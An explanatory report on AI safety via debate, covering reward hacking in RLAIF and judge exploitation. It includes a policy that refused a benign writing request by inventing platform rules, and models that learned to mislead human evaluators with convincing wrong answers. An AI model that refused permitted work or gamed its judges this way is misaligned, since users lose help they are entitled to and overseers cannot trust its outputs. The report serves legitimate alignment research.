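# Whether debate and adversarial critique resist convincing errors

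## What is a convincing error, and what is debate meant to do about it?

A convincing error is a wrong answer or argument that a judge accepts as right. Training AI models on a judge's approval favours answers that look right, and some of those will be wrong. Debate is a proposed training method for questions whose answers nobody can easily check. Two models argue opposing sides in a zero-sum game, and a judge picks the winner. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed it in *AI safety via debate* (2018) for tasks where an answer may have a flaw too subtle for a human to detect.

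In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Google DeepMind language model on competition mathematics and had a weaker model grade it. A clear example of a convincing error comes from a problem that first appeared in a 1988 American school competition. During the day, a boss gives a secretary nine letters to type, numbered 1 to 9 and delivered in that order, placing each on top of the pile. The secretary types the top letter whenever there is time. On the way to lunch, the secretary mentions having already typed letter 8. How many different typing orders are possible for the afternoon?

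The model answered 128. It reasoned that any of letters 1 to 7 might still be in the pile, which makes 2<sup>7</sup> = 128 possible piles. Letter 9 would then arrive on top, and the secretary would type from the top down, so each pile would give exactly one order. The judge called this reasoning sound and accepted the answer. LIVE by Po-Shen Loh's *1988 AIME Problem 15* gives the correct answer, 704, with a short solution.

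The model made a wrong assumption about letter 9. According to the worked solution in Random Math's *Problem 15*, letter 9 may have been typed before lunch or at any point in the afternoon. If letters 2 and 5 are left in the pile, the secretary might type 5, 2 (having finished 9 in the morning); 9, 5, 2; 5, 9, 2; or 5, 2, 9. That makes four orders where the model counted one. In general, *k* leftover letters allow *k* + 2 orders, and adding this up over every possible pile gives 704.

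The judge's written evaluation came close to the flaw but missed it. It restated the argument with letter 9 typed last, although the model had put letter 9 first. Both orders are possible, which is why 128 is too low. The model had also padded its solution with remarks from an imaginary opponent who could find nothing wrong, but no real opponent took part in that training run. An opponent rewarded for finding mistakes could have written down "5, 9, 2" and asked where the solution counted it, and the judge could have checked that objection without solving the problem.

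### Training on a judge's verdicts

The model being trained, called the policy, writes answers to a large set of problems. The judge reads each answer, and the training program turns the verdict into a number called the reward. Kenton and colleagues collected eight separate verdicts on each answer from their judge and averaged them, so six acceptances out of eight gave a reward of 0.75. A reinforcement learning algorithm then adjusts the policy's weights to make highly rewarded answers more likely, and the cycle repeats many times. This process is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) when the judge is a human and reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) when the judge is a model.

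This training loop does not use the known correct answer, or ground truth. Kenton and colleagues had reference answers for every problem, but they withheld them from the judge and used them only to measure the effect of training. Withholding the answers simulates the situation in which a judge is needed, since a developer who had reliable answers would simply reward the policy for matching them.

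Many tasks have no answer key. Brown-Cohen and Kenton, in a blog post that shares the paper's title, give the example of code, which should be maintainable as well as pass its tests. No program can score maintainability properly. People could, but one attempt at a long task can run to millions of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), far more than people can review at the pace of training. Brown-Cohen and Kenton therefore expect developers to use current models to grade the next generation.

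In that arrangement, a weaker judge evaluates a stronger policy. A judge that cannot solve the problem has no answer of its own to compare with the policy's, so it must go by how the solution reads. The policy can then gain reward through the judge's mistakes instead of by being right, which is called judge exploitation or reward hacking. In the mathematics experiment, the judge got about 67% of the held-out problems right when tested as a solver. The policy began slightly below that level and soon passed it.

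The same can happen to human judges. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) found that training a model on human feedback did not make it better at its task, but human evaluators approved its wrong answers more often.

### The set-ups

In the simplest arrangement, the policy gives an answer and the judge grades it unaided. This is the set-up that let 128 through. It differs from the baseline that *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) calls direct question-answering, in which the judge answers the question itself with no help from a stronger model. Comparing results against that baseline shows whether hearing arguments improved on what the judge already knew.

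In consultancy, one model argues to the judge with no opponent, and the judge can ask it questions. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, ran every question twice, assigning the consultant the correct answer once and the wrong answer once. Half of all consultants therefore argue for a wrong answer, however capable they are. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues intend this as a worst case of RLHF, where the feedback does not distinguish right answers from wrong ones. A policy in ordinary training picks its own answers and may be right much more than half the time, so debate can beat consultancy without beating the judge alone. Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026), in *Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking*, instead use "consultancy" for what this report calls the judge alone.

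A single critique adds an opponent, the critic, who argues that the proposer's answer is wrong. The judge reads both the answer and the critique before deciding. If the proposer's reward is *r*, the critic's is 1 − *r*, so if the proposer wins six of eight verdicts, it gets 0.75 and the critic gets 0.25. The critic gets nothing for agreeing with a correct answer.

Debate with rebuttals lets the proposer reply to the critic. In the version that Kenton and colleagues trained, the exchange ends with that reply. In the longest version that Wells and colleagues trained, the critic answers the rebuttal and speaks last. Other experiments have no proposer. Khan and colleagues assigned opposite answers to two debaters, who wrote their arguments simultaneously over three rounds. The debaters could also read a story that the judge could not, which is called a hidden-evidence setting.

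Developers who use debate to train a model don't need to run it after training. Brown-Cohen and Kenton keep only the proposer's first answer from the exchange. In their view, a critic may even lie, as long as the pressure it applies makes that first answer correct.

### Self-play and best-of-n

In self-play, one model plays both sides of the game. Kenton and colleagues used a single policy with a separate prompt for each role. About half of each training batch trained it as a proposer and half as a critic, and both halves updated the same weights. The opponent therefore changes along with the player, while the judge stays fixed. This makes a steady win rate hard to interpret, because both sides may be improving at the same speed or neither may be improving. For this reason, they also matched proposers against critics from slightly earlier and later in training.

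Best-of-n is a cheap stand-in for training. The experimenter samples *n* outputs from an unchanged model and keeps the one that the judge, or a model imitating the judge, scores highest. Arcadia Alignment's *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization* (2026) works out how hard this selects. Take a pool of *N* answers and rank them by score, with the top answer at rank *N*. If the experimenter draws *n* of them with replacement and keeps the best, the chance of ending up with the answer at rank *r* is

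(*r*/*N*)<sup>*n*</sup> − ((*r* − 1)/*N*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

In a pool of 50, the judge's favourite has a 2% chance of being selected when *n* is 1 and about an 18% chance when *n* is 10. If the favourite is a convincing error, increasing *n* lowers the policy's accuracy.

Wells and colleagues point out a limit of using best-of-n as a stand-in for reinforcement learning. Best-of-n can only turn up behaviour that the original model already shows occasionally. Reinforcement learning changes the model gradually and can arrive at behaviour that was almost impossible at the start, so an error that never appears under best-of-n may still appear in training.

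### Win rate, judge accuracy and answer accuracy

Debate experiments measure three easily confused quantities. Win rate is the share of verdicts that go to a given debater, and calculating it doesn't require knowing the ground truth. Judge accuracy is how often the verdict matches the ground truth. Answer accuracy is how often the policy's own answer is correct, whatever the judge decides.

The invented numbers below show how they come apart. Each row describes 100 answers from a proposer, and the win rate is the proposer's.

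| Stage | Right, accepted | Right, rejected | Wrong, accepted | Wrong, rejected | Win rate | Judge accuracy | Answer accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50 | 10 | 10 | 30 | 60% | 80% | 60% |
| Policy has learned to persuade | 54 | 1 | 36 | 9 | 90% | 63% | 55% |
| Critic has learned to bluff | 30 | 40 | 2 | 28 | 32% | 58% | 70% |
| Policy has learned the mathematics | 66 | 9 | 7 | 18 | 73% | 84% | 75% |

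In the second row, the policy wins nine verdicts in ten but is right less often than when it started. A developer who could see only the reward would think this was the best result in the table. In the third row, the critic wins with spurious critiques, which are objections to correct answers or made-up objections, both meant to win the verdict. The judge rejects most of the correct answers, yet the policy has become more accurate. This can happen because training compares answers with one another. If a correct answer loses even slightly less often than a wrong one, the policy keeps moving towards correct answers.

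A developer who deploys the policy's answers needs answer accuracy, while someone who plans to hold a debate and act on the verdict needs judge accuracy. When experimenters assign the sides, as Khan and colleagues did, they can measure only judge accuracy, because they have decided in advance which debater will be wrong.

### What it means to resist

From here on, a training method resists convincing errors if answer accuracy does not fall and the judge's verdicts keep tracking the truth as the judge's reward rises during training. The last row of the table meets both conditions. The third row meets only the accuracy condition, and its result is more worrying than the 70% suggests, because the policy is learning from a signal that is mostly wrong about its correct answers.

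The first condition is that accuracy must hold up over long training, not just reach a high peak. Outside an experiment, nobody can see answer accuracy, so nobody knows when to stop training. A method that reaches 75% accuracy and then declines is therefore of little use to a developer.

The second condition needs a better measure than judge accuracy. A judge who accepted everything from a policy that is right 90% of the time would score 90% without having told a single right answer from a wrong one. Kenton and colleagues use the Matthews correlation coefficient instead. Writing *TP* for right answers accepted, *TN* for wrong answers rejected, *FP* for wrong answers accepted and *FN* for right answers rejected, it is

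(*TP*·*TN* − *FP*·*FN*) / √((*TP* + *FP*)(*TP* + *FN*)(*TN* + *FP*)(*TN* + *FN*)).

Perfect verdicts score 1, and verdicts unrelated to the truth score about 0. The four rows of the table score 0.58, 0.30, 0.36 and 0.59. By this measure, the judge in the last row tells right answers from wrong ones about as well as it did before training. Its accuracy still rose from 80% to 84%, because it accepted a larger share of the right answers (88%, up from 83%) and had more of them to judge. It caught a slightly smaller share of the wrong ones (72%, down from 75%).

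The phrase "as the reward rises" does not always apply, because a critic that improves alongside the proposer can keep the proposer's reward flat through a long, healthy training run. In that case, we should check whether both conditions hold as training continues.

### Two opposed expectations

The hope for debate rests on a claim by Irving and colleagues that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If the claim holds, a critic rewarded for winning will find the flaw in a wrong answer and show it to the judge, so the policy will earn more reward by being right. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, add the condition that models must get better at refuting as fast as they get better at arguing.

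There is also reason to expect the opposite, because debate rewards models for persuading the judge. Wells and colleagues note that one might therefore expect strong models to find ways to exploit a weaker judge, and Arcadia Alignment worries that models will become compelling faster than they become accurate on hard-to-verify questions. The same verdict determines the critic's reward and the proposer's, so the critic gains as much from a bluff the judge believes as from identifying a real flaw.

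## Why does a policy learn to exploit a fixed judge or critic?

A policy can learn to exploit a judge without intending to deceive anyone. Each round of training makes the policy more likely to give the kinds of answer that the judge accepts most often. If the judge accepts some kind of wrong answer more often than it accepts correct ones, the policy will learn to give that kind of wrong answer.

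### Selection by acceptance rate

Suppose the judge accepts answers of type *i* with probability *a<sub>i</sub>*, and *x<sub>i</sub>* is that type's current share of the policy's answers. One round of selection changes the share to

*x<sub>i</sub>*′ = *x<sub>i</sub>a<sub>i</sub>* / (*x*<sub>1</sub>*a*<sub>1</sub> + *x*<sub>2</sub>*a*<sub>2</sub> + …).

The denominator is the overall acceptance rate. Dividing by it makes the shares add up to one again.

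In this example with invented numbers, a policy's answers are 60% correct, 30% plain errors and 10% convincing errors. The judge accepts 90% of the correct answers, 10% of the plain errors and 95% of the convincing errors. (A convincing error can do better than a correct answer if the correct one contains a hard step that the judge sometimes doubts.) In the first round, the judge accepts 0.54 + 0.03 + 0.095 = 0.665 of all answers, so the correct share rises to 0.54/0.665, or 81.2%.

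| Rounds of training | Correct | Plain errors | Convincing errors | Acceptance, all answers | Acceptance, wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60.0% | 30.0% | 10.0% | 66.5% | 31% |
| 1 | 81.2% | 4.5% | 14.3% | 87.1% | 75% |
| 2 | 83.9% | 0.5% | 15.6% | 90.4% | 92% |
| 10 | 77.7% | 0.0% | 22.3% | 91.1% | 95% |
| 20 | 67.0% | 0.0% | 33.0% | 91.6% | 95% |
| 33 | 50.2% | 0.0% | 49.8% | 92.5% | 95% |
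| 50 | 28.7% | 0.0% | 71.3% | 93.6% | 95% |

Accuracy rises for two rounds because plain errors almost vanish and correct answers take up most of their share. After that, almost all the remaining answers are either correct or convincing errors, and the ratio of convincing errors to correct answers grows by a factor of 0.95/0.90, or about 1.056, every round. The two are equally common by about round 33.

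In this model, each round raises the overall acceptance rate by the variance of the acceptance rates across the current answers, divided by their mean, so the overall rate can never fall. The reward curve therefore does not show the decline in accuracy.

Rare errors are even harder to anticipate because a short run would give no hint of them. If a convincing error starts as one answer in 10,000 and all the others are correct, it takes about 85 rounds at the same factor of 1.056 to reach 1% of answers and about 170 to reach half.

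### Random mistakes and systematic ones

Some theory seems to promise a happier ending. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analysed GRPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm that samples several answers to one question and rewards each according to how it compares with the group. They found the same selection dynamics, in which types that earn more than the average reward grow and the others shrink. They then assumed that the checker accepts all correct answers at one rate and all wrong answers at another. Under that assumption, the direction of learning depends only on the gap between the two rates, a quantity known as Youden's index:

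*J* = P(accepted | correct) − P(accepted | wrong).

If *J* is positive, wrong answers die out, and a noisy checker only slows this. If *J* is negative, wrong answers take over. Rad and colleagues tested this prediction by training a small model on Python problems and corrupting its rewards by chosen amounts. Held-out accuracy switched from rising to falling as *J* dropped below zero. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on verifier errors, notes that the same factor appears in other work on noisy rewards.

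In the table above, *J* starts well above zero, at 0.59, but accuracy still collapses. The wrong answers in the table include both plain errors and errors the judge tends to accept. As training removes the plain errors, most of the remaining wrong answers are ones the judge tends to accept, so *J* drops to 0.15 after one round and −0.02 after two, when accuracy starts to fall. Rad and colleagues allow for error rates that drift during training, but their equation then gives only the direction of learning at that moment. A judge's performance on the original policy's answers is therefore a poor guide to how well it will perform during training.

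Over a long run, the policy's accuracy depends on whether the judge accepts correct answers more often than any kind of wrong answer the policy can produce. The judge can reject most correct answers and the policy can still improve. If the judge accepts 20% of correct answers and 5% of every kind of wrong answer, a policy that starts at 60% accuracy reaches 86%, 96% and 99% in the next three rounds.

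The same condition decides whether a critic helps. Suppose a critic's objections cut the acceptance rate of convincing errors from 95% to 60%. If the rate for correct answers falls only from 90% to 70%, correct answers are more common in the long run. If it falls to 55%, convincing errors become as common as correct answers at about round 21, instead of round 33 without the critic, because 60/55 is larger than 95/90. The critic then makes the policy worse, even though it stops more than a third of the convincing errors that used to get through.

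### Errors can spread even when they tie with correct answers

The selection model treats answer types as independent, but in a neural network they share weights, so an update that promotes one type can promote another. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) analyzes this effect in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), where the reward comes from an automatic check such as a set of unit tests. The paper assumes a checker that accepts every correct answer and some wrong ones, which it calls hacks. Correct answers and hacks earn the same reward, so under pure selection their ratio would never change.

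Let *s*<sub>G</sub>, *s*<sub>H</sub> and *s*<sub>N</sub> be the directions in weight space that most increase the log-probability of correct answers, hacks and rejected answers, and let *q* be the share of hacks among accepted answers. Moya and colleagues proved that *q* grows exactly when

(*s*<sub>H</sub> − *s*<sub>G</sub>)·(*s*<sub>G</sub> − *s*<sub>N</sub>) + *q*‖*s*<sub>H</sub> − *s*<sub>G</sub>‖² > 0.

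The first term, called leakage, is positive when the direction that favours correct answers over rejected ones also favours hacks over correct answers. An update towards confident, tidy write-ups might do this. The other term is never negative, and it grows with *q* if the directions stay the same, so it favours hacks more strongly as they become more common. If leakage is negative enough, hacks become less common, so the formula doesn't imply that every flawed checker ruins every policy. But a developer cannot rule out the growth of hacks just because errors earn no more than correct answers.

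### Policies trained against model judges

The most detailed recent evidence comes from Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. They studied open-ended requests, which have no answer key, so they used scores from a large "gold-standard" judge, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, as a stand-in for the truth. They trained smaller judges, with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, to imitate its scores from 0 to 9. They then trained three policies against the small judges for up to 1,200 steps and scored the policies separately with the gold-standard judge.

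Every policy trained against a small judge that gave a score straight away ended up exploiting it severely. Most earned the maximum score of 9 from their own judge while their gold-standard scores dropped. Larger judges allowed a higher peak and delayed the decline, but didn't prevent it. With the 14-billion-parameter judge, Liu and colleagues also tried four strengths of a penalty for moving away from the original model, but none prevented the decline. Giving that judge a scoring guide written by the gold-standard judge for each request didn't help either.

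Other small judges were trained on the gold-standard judge's written reasoning and reasoned before scoring. Policies trained against the 4- and 8-billion-parameter versions kept improving by the gold-standard judge's scores, slowly until somewhere between steps 700 and 1,000, and then rapidly. Based on those scores alone, the policies would appear not to have exploited their fixed judges.

Liu and colleagues found that their most successful policy earned high scores by refusing requests and inventing rules to justify the refusals. In one example, a user asked for at least 350 words on which habits to change to become successful. The policy refused, claiming that the platform's rules forbade it to write text. It then added a line announcing the end of its response, praised its own refusal as correct, and made up a set of rules banning the request. The gold-standard judge treated these rules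 as real and gave the answer 9 out of 9. The policy used this strategy in all of the more than 100 outputs that the researchers inspected. The judge's instructions already warned it about answers written to win a high score, and rewording them to target this trick didn't work.

The trick also worked on a judge that wasn't used in training. On the creative-writing half of Arena-Hard, a public benchmark, GPT-4.1 preferred the policy's answers to those of the baseline model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, about 90% of the time. That put a policy with 8 billion parameters above Gemini 2.5. The policy scored only 39% on the benchmark's hard prompts, but another policy, trained with a judge that compared pairs of answers, scored 86%, close to OpenAI's o3. These judges date from 2025 and much stronger ones now exist, but the policy was far weaker than the models it fooled, so being more capable than the policy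 isn't enough to protect a judge from being fooled.

Standard tests of the judges did not predict any of this. The 14-billion-parameter judge that scored without reasoning first agreed with the gold-standard judge slightly more than the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge did (87.8 against 85.9, where 100 is perfect agreement), yet the policies trained against it were the ones whose gold-standard scores collapsed. Reasoning judges that had not learned from the gold-standard judge's reasoning also failed to produce policies that the gold-standard judge rated highly. Plausibly, the successful small judges had copied the gold-standard judge's blind spots along with its skill, so a policy that exploited a blind spot in one could exploit it in the other.

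Having the policy grade its own answers does not remove the problem. Zhou (2026) argues in *More Convincing, Not More Correct* that such self-rewarding schemes fail structurally because they assume a model's verdict on an answer it is shown tracks whether the answer is correct.

### Policies that learned to mislead people

Two years earlier, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* had found the same effect with human evaluators. The researchers trained one model to answer questions about passages of about 5,000 tokens and another to write programs. Training directly on the evaluators' verdicts would have been too expensive, so they used substitutes. A model of human preferences supplied the reward for answering questions. The programming model was rewarded for passing the two simplest unit tests for each problem, because evaluators in a pilot study had mostly checked programs with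 a few simple tests.

The researchers then showed people answers from before and after training, without saying which were which. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes for each question, and ten programming students had ten minutes for each program. The table shows how far approval rose while correctness barely changed. The last two columns cover only problems that the model got wrong both before and after training.

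| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Wrong answers approved, before | Wrong answers approved, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model built for this task | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The evaluators were at least as careful with the programs written after training, spending slightly longer on them and writing slightly more tests. But the wrong programs were now harder to read and passed the three to five tests an evaluator typically wrote, whereas the earlier model's wrong programs usually failed the first test. When answering questions, the trained model invented more believable evidence and stopped contradicting itself halfway through an argument.

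In a control run, the researchers rewarded the models for true correctness instead. Accuracy improved, and the remaining errors misled people far less often. The convincing errors therefore came from the gap between what the reward measured and what was true, not from reinforcement learning itself. The evaluators worked under tight time limits, and the models were small by today's standards, so the percentages themselves may not carry over to other settings.

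Errors also become harder to spot as models get more capable, even without this kind of training. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) asked people to find flaws in summaries written by models of increasing ability. The share of summaries in which people found no flaw rose from under 15% for the weakest model to over 30% for the best. Some of that difference is real improvement, but even when people did find a flaw, model critics had more trouble writing a helpful critique of a stronger model's summary. A model's ability to criticize its own summaries improved faster than its summaries became harder to criticize, which is encouraging for debate. However, Saunders and colleagues trained their models only by imitation, and said they did not know whether the trend would survive reinforcement learning on both the answers and the critiques.

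### How far can training go before accuracy falls?

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) reported a well-known rise and fall like the one in the selection table, and introduced the design that Liu and colleagues later adapted. A reward model with 6 billion parameters served as the ground truth. It labelled pairs of answers, and smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, learned from those labels and supplied the reward.

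As the policy optimized the small model's score, the true score first rose and then fell. Gao and colleagues plotted it against a distance *d*, the square root of the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy's outputs have moved from those of the original model. For best-of-*n*, the true score followed

*R*(*d*) = *d*(*α* − *βd*),

and for reinforcement learning

*R*(*d*) = *d*(*α* − *β* log *d*).

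Here *α* describes how quickly optimization improves results at first, and *β* how quickly errors offset that improvement. The best-of-*n* curve peaks at *d* = *α*/(2*β*) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues fitted the curve on values of *n* up to 1,000 and used it to predict results up to *n* = 60,000, and the prediction held.

Larger reward models had a smaller *β*, so they allowed more training before the decline. A penalty on distance from the original model worked like stopping early, leaving the policy at an earlier point on the same curve without raising the curve. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) reports that later work found the same inverted U when training directly on human preferences without a reward model.

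Gao and colleagues attribute the decline in the true score mainly to answers unlike anything in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model will keep giving longer answers higher scores after extra words have stopped helping. If the small model's score were the true score plus well-behaved random noise, optimizing it would still raise the true score, though by less than the small model's score indicated. This fits the difference between random and systematic mistakes in the selection model.

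Gao and colleagues used their formula to derive a result that bears directly on debate, though they did not test it. Suppose a developer moves the policy the same total distance in *k* stages and trains a new reward model on fresh labels before each stage. Under simplifying assumptions, the final true score is higher by *βd* log *k* than with a single reward model. This suggests that replacing the reward model partway through training recovers some of the lost true score, with each extra replacement adding less than the one before.

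### A fixed critic is part of the fixed target

Adding a critic that never learns leaves the policy able to exploit the judge, even though the judge now hears both sides. The critic's objections depend only on the question, the answer and chance. The judge's verdict depends on the answer and those objections, so for a given question it ultimately depends on the answer alone, apart from chance. Each type of answer still has a certain acceptance rate, and selection still favours the type with the highest. The fixed critic changes these rates, perhaps greatly for the better, but the policy can now look for errors that get past both critic and judge.

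*RLAC* (2025), short for reinforcement learning with an adversarial critic, describes a coding experiment in which a critic proposes test cases that a program might fail and an external validator checks them. When the critic was held fixed, its tests narrowed to small variations on earlier ones, and the policy escaped detection by simplifying or cutting its programs instead of fixing the bugs. The policy levelled off at 92.1% of problems solved on the first try, against 93.3% with a critic that trained alongside it. The gap is small and accuracy did not fall, possibly because the validator kept the critic's objections accurate, but the policy avoided the tests in the way the argument predicts.

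A developer can't solve this problem by studying the training record more closely. Moya and colleagues imagine two worlds that differ only in which accepted answers are correct. Training never uses that information, so every answer, verdict and weight update is the same in both. No monitor working from the record alone can distinguish a world with hacks from one without, and no adjustment based on the record can guarantee fewer hacks without sacrificing correct answers. More verdicts from the same source don't help, but audits that reveal whether accepted answers are correct do. In the paper's language-model experiment, reward rose while correctness fell, and a correction based on audits of some answers reversed the trend. A critic can do an auditor's job only if its objections give the judge information about correctness that the judge can recognize as true.

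### Will every fixed source of reward be exploited?

Kenton and colleagues hypothesize that strong optimization against any fixed provider of reward, however intelligent, will find and exploit its flaws unless something in training prevents this. In every set-up they tried, a single policy trained directly on a model judge's verdicts learned to exploit the judge. Liu and colleagues' results also fit the hypothesis, including those with the reasoning judges, although seeing this required reading the outputs.

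The hypothesis is hard to refute as worded because nobody has defined "strong". If a policy fails to exploit its judge, a defender can reply that it should have trained for longer. A fair test would fix the amount of training in advance, well past the point at which similar runs have declined, and use a judge with known flaws. It would also need real ground truth. Liu and colleagues' experiment used a second model judge instead, and that judge was also fooled for most of the analysis. If accuracy stayed level throughout such a test, and the result held with other judges and policies, the hypothesis would be in doubt.

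The preregistered study *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) is the closest thing to a counterexample so far. It trained models from three families on programming problems with test suites that let some wrong programs through. The share of wrongly accepted programs drifted down in one family and stayed flat in the other two, and it also stayed flat in a follow-up run twice as long. One possible reason is that training favors answers that score higher than others. A test suite that passes a faulty program will normally pass it every time, just as it passes a correct one, so the faulty program has no advantage. A model judge's scores also depend on length, tone and confidence, so a wrong answer can score higher than a correct one. The result therefore counts against the claim that *any* flawed reward gets exploited at ordinary training lengths, but it is weaker evidence about judges that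 can be persuaded.

Kenton and colleagues suggest debate as the missing safeguard. A critic that trains alongside the policy can make the judge accept an error less often once that error becomes common, which a fixed critic cannot do. But the judge stays fixed, so the critic can also learn to exploit it. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably teach the players to exploit the judge unless the designers restrict them.

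## Why might an opponent make errors harder to hide?

A wrong answer that would convince a judge working alone must, in a debate, still look right after an opponent has picked out its weakest point and shown it to the judge. Irving and colleagues based their 2018 debate proposal on this idea. They also proved a result about how much a limited judge can settle, but the proof assumes perfect players, which trained models are not.

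### The best reply to a lie

In the original game, two debaters see a question and each states an answer. They take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit, and the judge then decides which debater gave the most true and useful information. The debaters choose their own answers, so both may give the same one and neither has to defend a wrong one.

Irving and colleagues use the example of choosing a vacation. The first debater suggests Alaska, and the second suggests Bali, which is warmer. The first objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. The second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. A judge who stopped the debate early would miss either the passport problem or its solution, so the debate should run until one side has no reply that could change the judge's mind.

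Suppose two debaters are arguing about the best place for a vacation. One proposes Alaska and the other proposes Bali. If the first debater then switches to Hawaii, they should lose, because switching concedes that Alaska was not the best choice. This rule keeps debates short because each statement has to answer the previous one, so the debaters follow one line of argument instead of covering beaches, prices and weather.

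Lying may be harder than refuting a lie because a lie has to fit everything the judge can check, so defending it tends to take more lies. Suppose the debaters can see a photograph of a cat and the judge cannot. The honest debater says that the centre of a small rectangle is the cat's green eye. The liar, who has claimed the animal is a dog, says it is a blade of grass. But grass would also leave green at the top or bottom of the rectangle, and the honest debater can point there next. The honest debater only has to find one inconsistency in the liar's account. Irving and colleagues played this game informally with people and found it extremely difficult to lie, but they left formal tests to later work.

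"AI Safety via Debate" expresses the hope that, if lying is harder than refuting a lie, both debaters will tell the truth as convincingly as they can at a Nash equilibrium, where neither could do better by changing strategy alone. The paper also considers rewarding both debaters for honesty. But nobody can define honesty in advance, so two debaters who could both win might agree on a consistent false story.

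### One path through a tree of arguments

A small invented game shows why the judge doesn't need to hear every argument. The proposer defends an answer with argument A or B. The critic picks one of two objections, and the proposer picks one of two replies. Each of the eight possible debates ends in a short claim the judge can check, and the proposer wins if that claim is true.

| Proposer's argument | Critic's objection | Final claim after reply 1 | Final claim after reply 2 |
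|---|---|---|---|
| A | A1 | False | True |
| A | A2 | False | False |
| B | B1 | True | False |
| B | B2 | False | True |

We can find the best play by working backwards from the final claims. If the proposer opens with A, a good critic chooses A2, and both of the proposer's replies lose. If the proposer opens with B, each objection has a reply that ends in a true claim. A good proposer therefore opens with B and wins whatever the critic does. In this game, the answer is right exactly when the proposer has such an opening.

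Only three of the eight final claims are true, so a judge who checked one at random would usually reject the answer, even though it is right. If both players play well, they reach a claim that gives the correct verdict. If the last entry in the table were "False" instead, the critic could beat B with B2, so the proposer would have no winning opening and the answer would be wrong. The verdict therefore depends on the whole tree, although the judge sees only one path.

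If there are two options at each turn, a debate of 20 statements has 1,048,576 possible endings, but the judge reads only 20 statements and checks one claim. Similarly, an amateur watching two professionals play Go can't evaluate the moves but can count the score at the end.

### What a limited judge can settle

Irving and colleagues made this precise with complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time or memory needed to solve them. They replaced the human judge with a program, *H*, that runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length.

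Working alone, *H* can answer the questions in a class called P. If a model proposes a solution *x* and *H* only has to check it, the class becomes NP, which includes puzzles like large sudokus whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check. With a critic, the proposer has to find an *x* that survives every objection *y*:

∃*x* ∀*y* *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*) = 1.

The symbols mean "there is an *x* such that, for every *y*, the judge accepts". Each further turn adds another "there is" or "for every". If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, perfect play settles every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. The proof relies on an older theorem that any such problem can be written as a game like the one in the table, with a quick check at the end. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*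 (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) traces the underlying idea to work on computation from 1981.

For example, suppose the proposer claims that there are 26 primes up to 100, when there are really 25, and splits the total into 15 from 1 to 50 and 11 from 51 to 100. The judge confirms that the parts add up. The critic knows that the second range holds only 10 primes and disputes that half. The proposer then has to split it again, and if the total is false, at least one part must be false too. The dispute might narrow to 76–100, 89–100, 95–100, 98–100, 98–99 and finally the claim that 99 is prime, which the judge can reject by dividing by 3. Seven halvings are enough for 100 numbers, and 30 for a billion. A proposer who starts with the correct count can answer every challenge truthfully and win.

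The judge may not need to read the whole debate. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) proved that for any problem an efficient debate can decide, the number of bits the judge must inspect grows at most logarithmically with the question's length.

A 1992 theorem shows that a single untrusted prover can convince a polynomial-time checker of any true result in PSPACE, so in theory an opponent isn't always necessary. However, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, note that methods of this kind need an exact mathematical definition of a correct answer. Nobody can write such a definition for a human judge's standards. A developer can only show the judge a claim and see the verdict. Under that restriction the single-prover theorem fails, but two competing provers still make efficient checking possible.

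Irving and colleagues call the complexity results "analogies only". Their theorem assumes a judge who has limited time but never makes a mistake, so it covers errors hidden by the size of an argument but not errors that a judge would accept even after examining them directly.

### A judge that sees only a few pixels

The 2018 paper also tested debate on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Irving and colleagues first trained a judge to recognize digits from four or six randomly chosen nonzero pixels. Two players then saw the whole image. One argued for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one, and they took turns revealing one pixel at a time to the judge. The judge chose whichever of the two digits it scored higher.

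The players were search programs, not trained models. Before each move, they simulated 10,000 continuations using the actual judge. In the main version, the liar had to commit to a wrong digit before play began. The researchers tried all nine wrong digits for each image and counted the image as a loss for the honest player if the liar won with any of them. In the harder version, the liar didn't have to commit and won if the judge settled on any wrong digit. The last three columns show how often the honest player won.

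| Pixels | Liar commits to a digit | Judge's accuracy on random pixels | Honest player first | Liar first | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Yes | 48.2% | 83.8% | 86.7% | 85.2% |
| 4 | No | 48.2% | 51.0% | 68.4% | 59.7% |
| 6 | Yes | 59.4% | 87.4% | 90.4% | 88.9% |
| 6 | No | 59.4% | 67.4% | 81.5% | 74.4% |

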